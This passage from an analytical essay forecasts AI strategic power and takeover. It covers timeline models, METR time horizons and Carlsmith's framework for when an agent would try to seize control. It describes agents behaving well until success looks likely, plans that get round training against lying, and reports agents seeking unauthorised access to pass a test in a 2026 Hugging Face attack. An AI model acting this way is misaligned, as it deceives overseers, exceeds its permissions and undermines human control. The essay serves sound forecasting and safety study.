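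Carlsmith warns that this method can mislead. People may fail to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. Adding premises also tends to lower the result, because people rarely give any premise a probability close to 100 per cent. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so he treats his figure as a lower bound.

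### Forecasts based on automated AI research

Carlsmith's calculation doesn't give a date, so forecasters who want one usually extrapolate a trend. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo, predicts when companies will have an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

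The project originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. But nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether horizon growth will speed up. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one assumption about this speed-up could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

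In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore gave most weight to *uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because they have AI. In the simplest version of the new method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is 2 now, that it needs to reach 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. The automated coder would then arrive in about 21 months (5 × log₂ 19), in spring 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With the other guesses unchanged, the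 automated coder would arrive in about 13 months if uplift is 4 now, and in almost four years if it is 1.04.

Kwa's own model doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He assumes that people still do every research task that AI can't, and that these tasks limit the speed of research. If AI automates a fraction *f* of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest and do them 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. This is twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as fast when it does 99 per cent. The model's median forecast is that AI will reach 99 per cent in 2032.

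Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a November 2026 METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

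Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. It finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The two findings could both be true. METR acknowledged that its figure came from easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real progress, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic.

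Like AGI, automated AI research could come well before or well after AI systems become able to take control. Forecasters would need to estimate separately how long the gap between the two would last and whether people would use that time to limit the systems' access. The AI Futures Project assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any government action to slow it.

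Automated research still matters to strategic power because faster progress makes a short lead more valuable. If AI capabilities doubled every year, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have systems 1.4 times as capable as theirs. If capabilities doubled every month, the same lead would make its systems 64 times as capable.

### What time horizons measure

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the time people take. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person one hour and 50 per cent of those that take four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* would give it an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a 50 per cent horizon of four hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, so the agent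 might finish them in minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. By May 2026, METR reported only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considered longer measurements unreliable with the tasks it had.

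In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of the systems' abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

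This kind of judgement is probably closer to strategic skill than coding is, since a strategist often has to choose a direction long before anyone can tell whether it was right. The results suggest that forecasters who relied on the coding trend would expect strategic skill too soon.

The units can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly became harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but beyond that difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of horizons needn't mean that skill is growing steadily.

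Time horizons mainly measure one part of strategic skill, the ability to carry out a long task and recover from mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Few such tasks require an agent to win allies or outwit an opponent. The tests also reveal almost nothing about resources or position, because METR supplies the agent's tools and access.

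### What revenue measures

The AI Futures Project also uses the leading AI company's revenue to predict when the automated coder will arrive. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The project extrapolates this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. It recognises that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

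Revenue is a better measure of resources than of skill. It is also a rough measure of position, because companies that pay for AI agents usually give them access to files, customers and software. But the money belongs to the developer, so an AI agent could use it for its own goals only by stealing some or influencing how the developer spends it. Revenue is therefore more useful for forecasting how much power the people who run AI companies will have than how much AI agents will have.

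Some of the most worrying uses of AI would barely affect a developer's revenue. In Kokotajlo's example, a political faction pays a million dollars a day for a hidden AI strategist. That would add $365 million a year to the developer's sales, but nobody could tell from the total that this customer mattered more than any other.

Uplift reflects both an AI's skill and its position, since engineers get faster only if the AI is good at their work and they let it do some of that work. But uplift measures people and AI working together, and it could be high because people had already handed over most of their work to the AI.

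### An illustration: combining skill and resources

Even with perfect measurements of skill and resources, forecasters would have to decide how to combine them. As an invented example, suppose an AI agent's strategic skill doubles three times a year and its resources double once a year. Both start at 1, and the agent could take control once its power reached 64. Since 64 is 2⁶, power has to double six times.

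| How skill and resources combine | Power after *t* years | Years to reach 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Only skill counts | 2^(3*t*) | 2 |
| Power is the square root of skill × resources | 2^(2*t*) | 3 |
| The scarcer of the two sets the limit | 2^*t* | 6 |

The choice of rule moves the date by up to four years, much more than small errors in the trends do. If skill doubled 2.7 times a year instead of three, the first two dates would be about three months later and the third wouldn't change. If resources doubled 0.9 times a year, the third date would be eight months later.

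Kwa and the AI Futures Project had to make a similar choice about how researchers' labour and computing power combine to produce AI progress. Kwa multiplies the two, much as the square-root rule does. The AI Futures Model's central setting is −0.15, on a scale where 0 is Kwa's rule and minus infinity means that the scarcer factor sets the limit. In the illustration, with equal weight on skill and resources, −0.15 would move the date from 3 years to about 3.3, so the two models nearly agree on how the factors combine. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for strategic skill and resources.

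Cortés succeeded with a few hundred soldiers by using skill to get resources he lacked, which is evidence against a strict version of the third rule. It also means the two trends aren't independent. An agent that could turn skill into money would gain resources faster as its skill grew, so a forecaster who extrapolated each trend separately would predict too late a date.

Position can matter even more than the choice between these rules. Suppose power is the cube root of skill × resources × position, and people never give the agent more access or authority than it has now. The agent's power would then take four and a half years to reach 64. If the scarcest of the three factors limited its power instead, it would never reach 64.

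### Breaking the forecast into smaller claims

A forecast that gives only a date doesn't show any of these choices. *Causal Power*, a 2026 proposal by the policy organisation Compact, would make them visible. It would break scenarios such as gradual disempowerment into small claims that people can dispute separately, and link them into pathways showing which claims lead to which. Forecasters would then attach a measurable indicator to each claim where possible and write questions that later events could settle.

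Compact divides the claim that "humans remain in the loop" into five: a person has a place in the chain of decisions, gets the information needed to judge a decision, has time to act before it takes effect, has the authority to refuse, and can refuse with real consequences. A forecaster could look for evidence on each. For example, a company's staff might have the authority to refuse an AI agent's purchases but only three seconds to review each one, which is too little time.

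This suits strategic power, because position consists of many such details. It also lets forecasters show where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that an agent could earn money but doubt that a company would let it spend the money freely, while someone else might hold the opposite view.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate, though. If someone gave each of the five claims a 90 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 per cent. Carlsmith described this problem with long lists of premises. The claims may not be independent either, since companies that neglect one safeguard may well neglect others. Compact warns that a neat diagram can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, and that deciding when to stop dividing claims is a matter of judgement. The proposal is also new, so there is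 no record yet of whether these maps improve forecasts. Compact plans to develop four or five of them with the scenario writers.

### When an AI agent would try to take control

An AI agent that could take control might not want to. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out conditions under which trying would be rational for the agent. It has to make plans, stick to them and consider plans that involve taking over. It also has to care about results far enough ahead that it would have time to gain power and use it. Finally, taking over has to look better to the agent than its best alternative, which depends on five things:

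- *satisfaction*: how much it values the best option that doesn't involve taking over
- *ambition*: how much it values the result if it succeeds
- *inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- *chance of success*
- *failure aversion*: how much it dislikes trying and failing

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith applies these ideas to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. She will have to live abroad under another name if she succeeds, and may go to prison if she fails.

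If *p* is the chance of success, one can write the condition for trying roughly as

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose the employee's ambition is 100, her inhibition is 20, her failure aversion is 60 and her satisfaction with her present life is 50. With a 50 per cent chance of success, stealing is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, less than her present satisfaction of 50, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 79 per cent. If the company raised her satisfaction to 90, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed.

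An agent with more options is more likely to find one it doesn't object to. Suppose the employee found a way to take the money that didn't feel to her like lying or stealing. Her inhibition would fall to 0, and a 69 per cent chance of success would be enough. Developers might train an AI agent never to lie, but the agent might still find a plan that relies on statements it doesn't classify as lies.

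Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover depends heavily on agents being powerful enough to take over very easily and in many ways. Such an agent would have little reason to worry about failure or inhibitions, so even a slight preference for control could lead it to take over. If takeover were difficult, or possible in only one or two ways, the agent's other motives would matter much more. The attempt might also damage what the agent wanted, as an invasion can ruin the rich country the invader hoped to gain.

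Strategic power therefore affects both whether an agent could succeed and whether it would try, so forecasters can't treat the two as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI agents will be able to take control by some date. Based on the behaviour of today's agents, the forecaster also gives a 1 per cent chance that agents with that ability would try, and multiplies the two to get 0.2 per cent. But today's agents have almost no chance of success, so even agents that would like control have good reason not to try. Like the employee, an agent could behave well for years and then, with the same goals, act differently once its chance of success was high enough.

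Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a formal model in which absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares only about outcomes could not be in a better position, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about only slightly changes the value of its best option. Forecasters could therefore predict that many agents with a good chance of gaining such power would try to, unless their alternatives were already very good or the attempt required very large sacrifices.

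Tarsney expects to predict much less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He also allows that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. A measure of strategic power would therefore be most useful for predicting motives if one agent, or a group acting together, were close to overwhelming everyone else, and by then forecasters would have little time to warn anyone.

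### Evidence that AI systems seek power

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong conceptual arguments that some AI systems would seek power, but weak evidence that any had done so, and no convincing case of one doing so in the real world because of misaligned goals. Hadshar reviewed published research and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical of existential risk. She found many examples of systems that met the literal terms of a goal in ways their developers didn't intend. In one, an AI agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles and repeatedly crashed because this scored more points than finishing the race. Some language models also expressed a willingness to seek power, but they might only have been imitating text from their training data.

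The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that finding out of date. OpenAI's agents sought access mainly to pass a test, which fits the instrumental convergence thesis.

However, most of the agents seem to have lacked the long-term goal that Carlsmith's account requires. The attack is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes seek unauthorised access when it helps with a task, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting control over people.

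### Two questions that observation could settle

Forecasters need questions that later events can answer without an argument about what "power" means. One such question would test whether people with AI can keep pace with an agent in business:

*Before 1 January 2030, will researchers publish a trial in which an AI agent starts with $10,000, runs a real business for a year without human direction and ends with more money than the median of at least ten human teams?*

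Each team would use the same AI model as the agent and have the same starting money and legal rights, but its members would have to approve every major decision. The researchers would publish their rules in advance and score each side by its cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus debts. If nobody published such a trial, the question would be void, since a lack of trials wouldn't show that people were ahead. A yes would be evidence of strategic skill in business, and of how much requiring human approval hinders a team that competes with an autonomous agent.

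A different question would test whether AI agents try to keep power that people want back:

*Before 1 January 2029, will an AI developer or a government publish a report, confirmed by outside investigators, that an AI agent kept money, computing power or access without permission for at least 30 days after people first tried to take it back?*

The agent or its copies would have to use what they had kept during those 30 days, so a forgotten password that still worked wouldn't count. A case in which a person told the agent to do it wouldn't count either. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify, because the agents lost their access within days.

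A known case of an agent keeping power despite opposition would be strong evidence that agents can hold on to at least some power. The absence of known cases would be harder to interpret, since developers might fail to notice a case or keep it secret, and agents might be waiting for a better chance. That absence would be more reassuring if investigators had looked carefully and agents had passed up opportunities when they had good reason to expect success.
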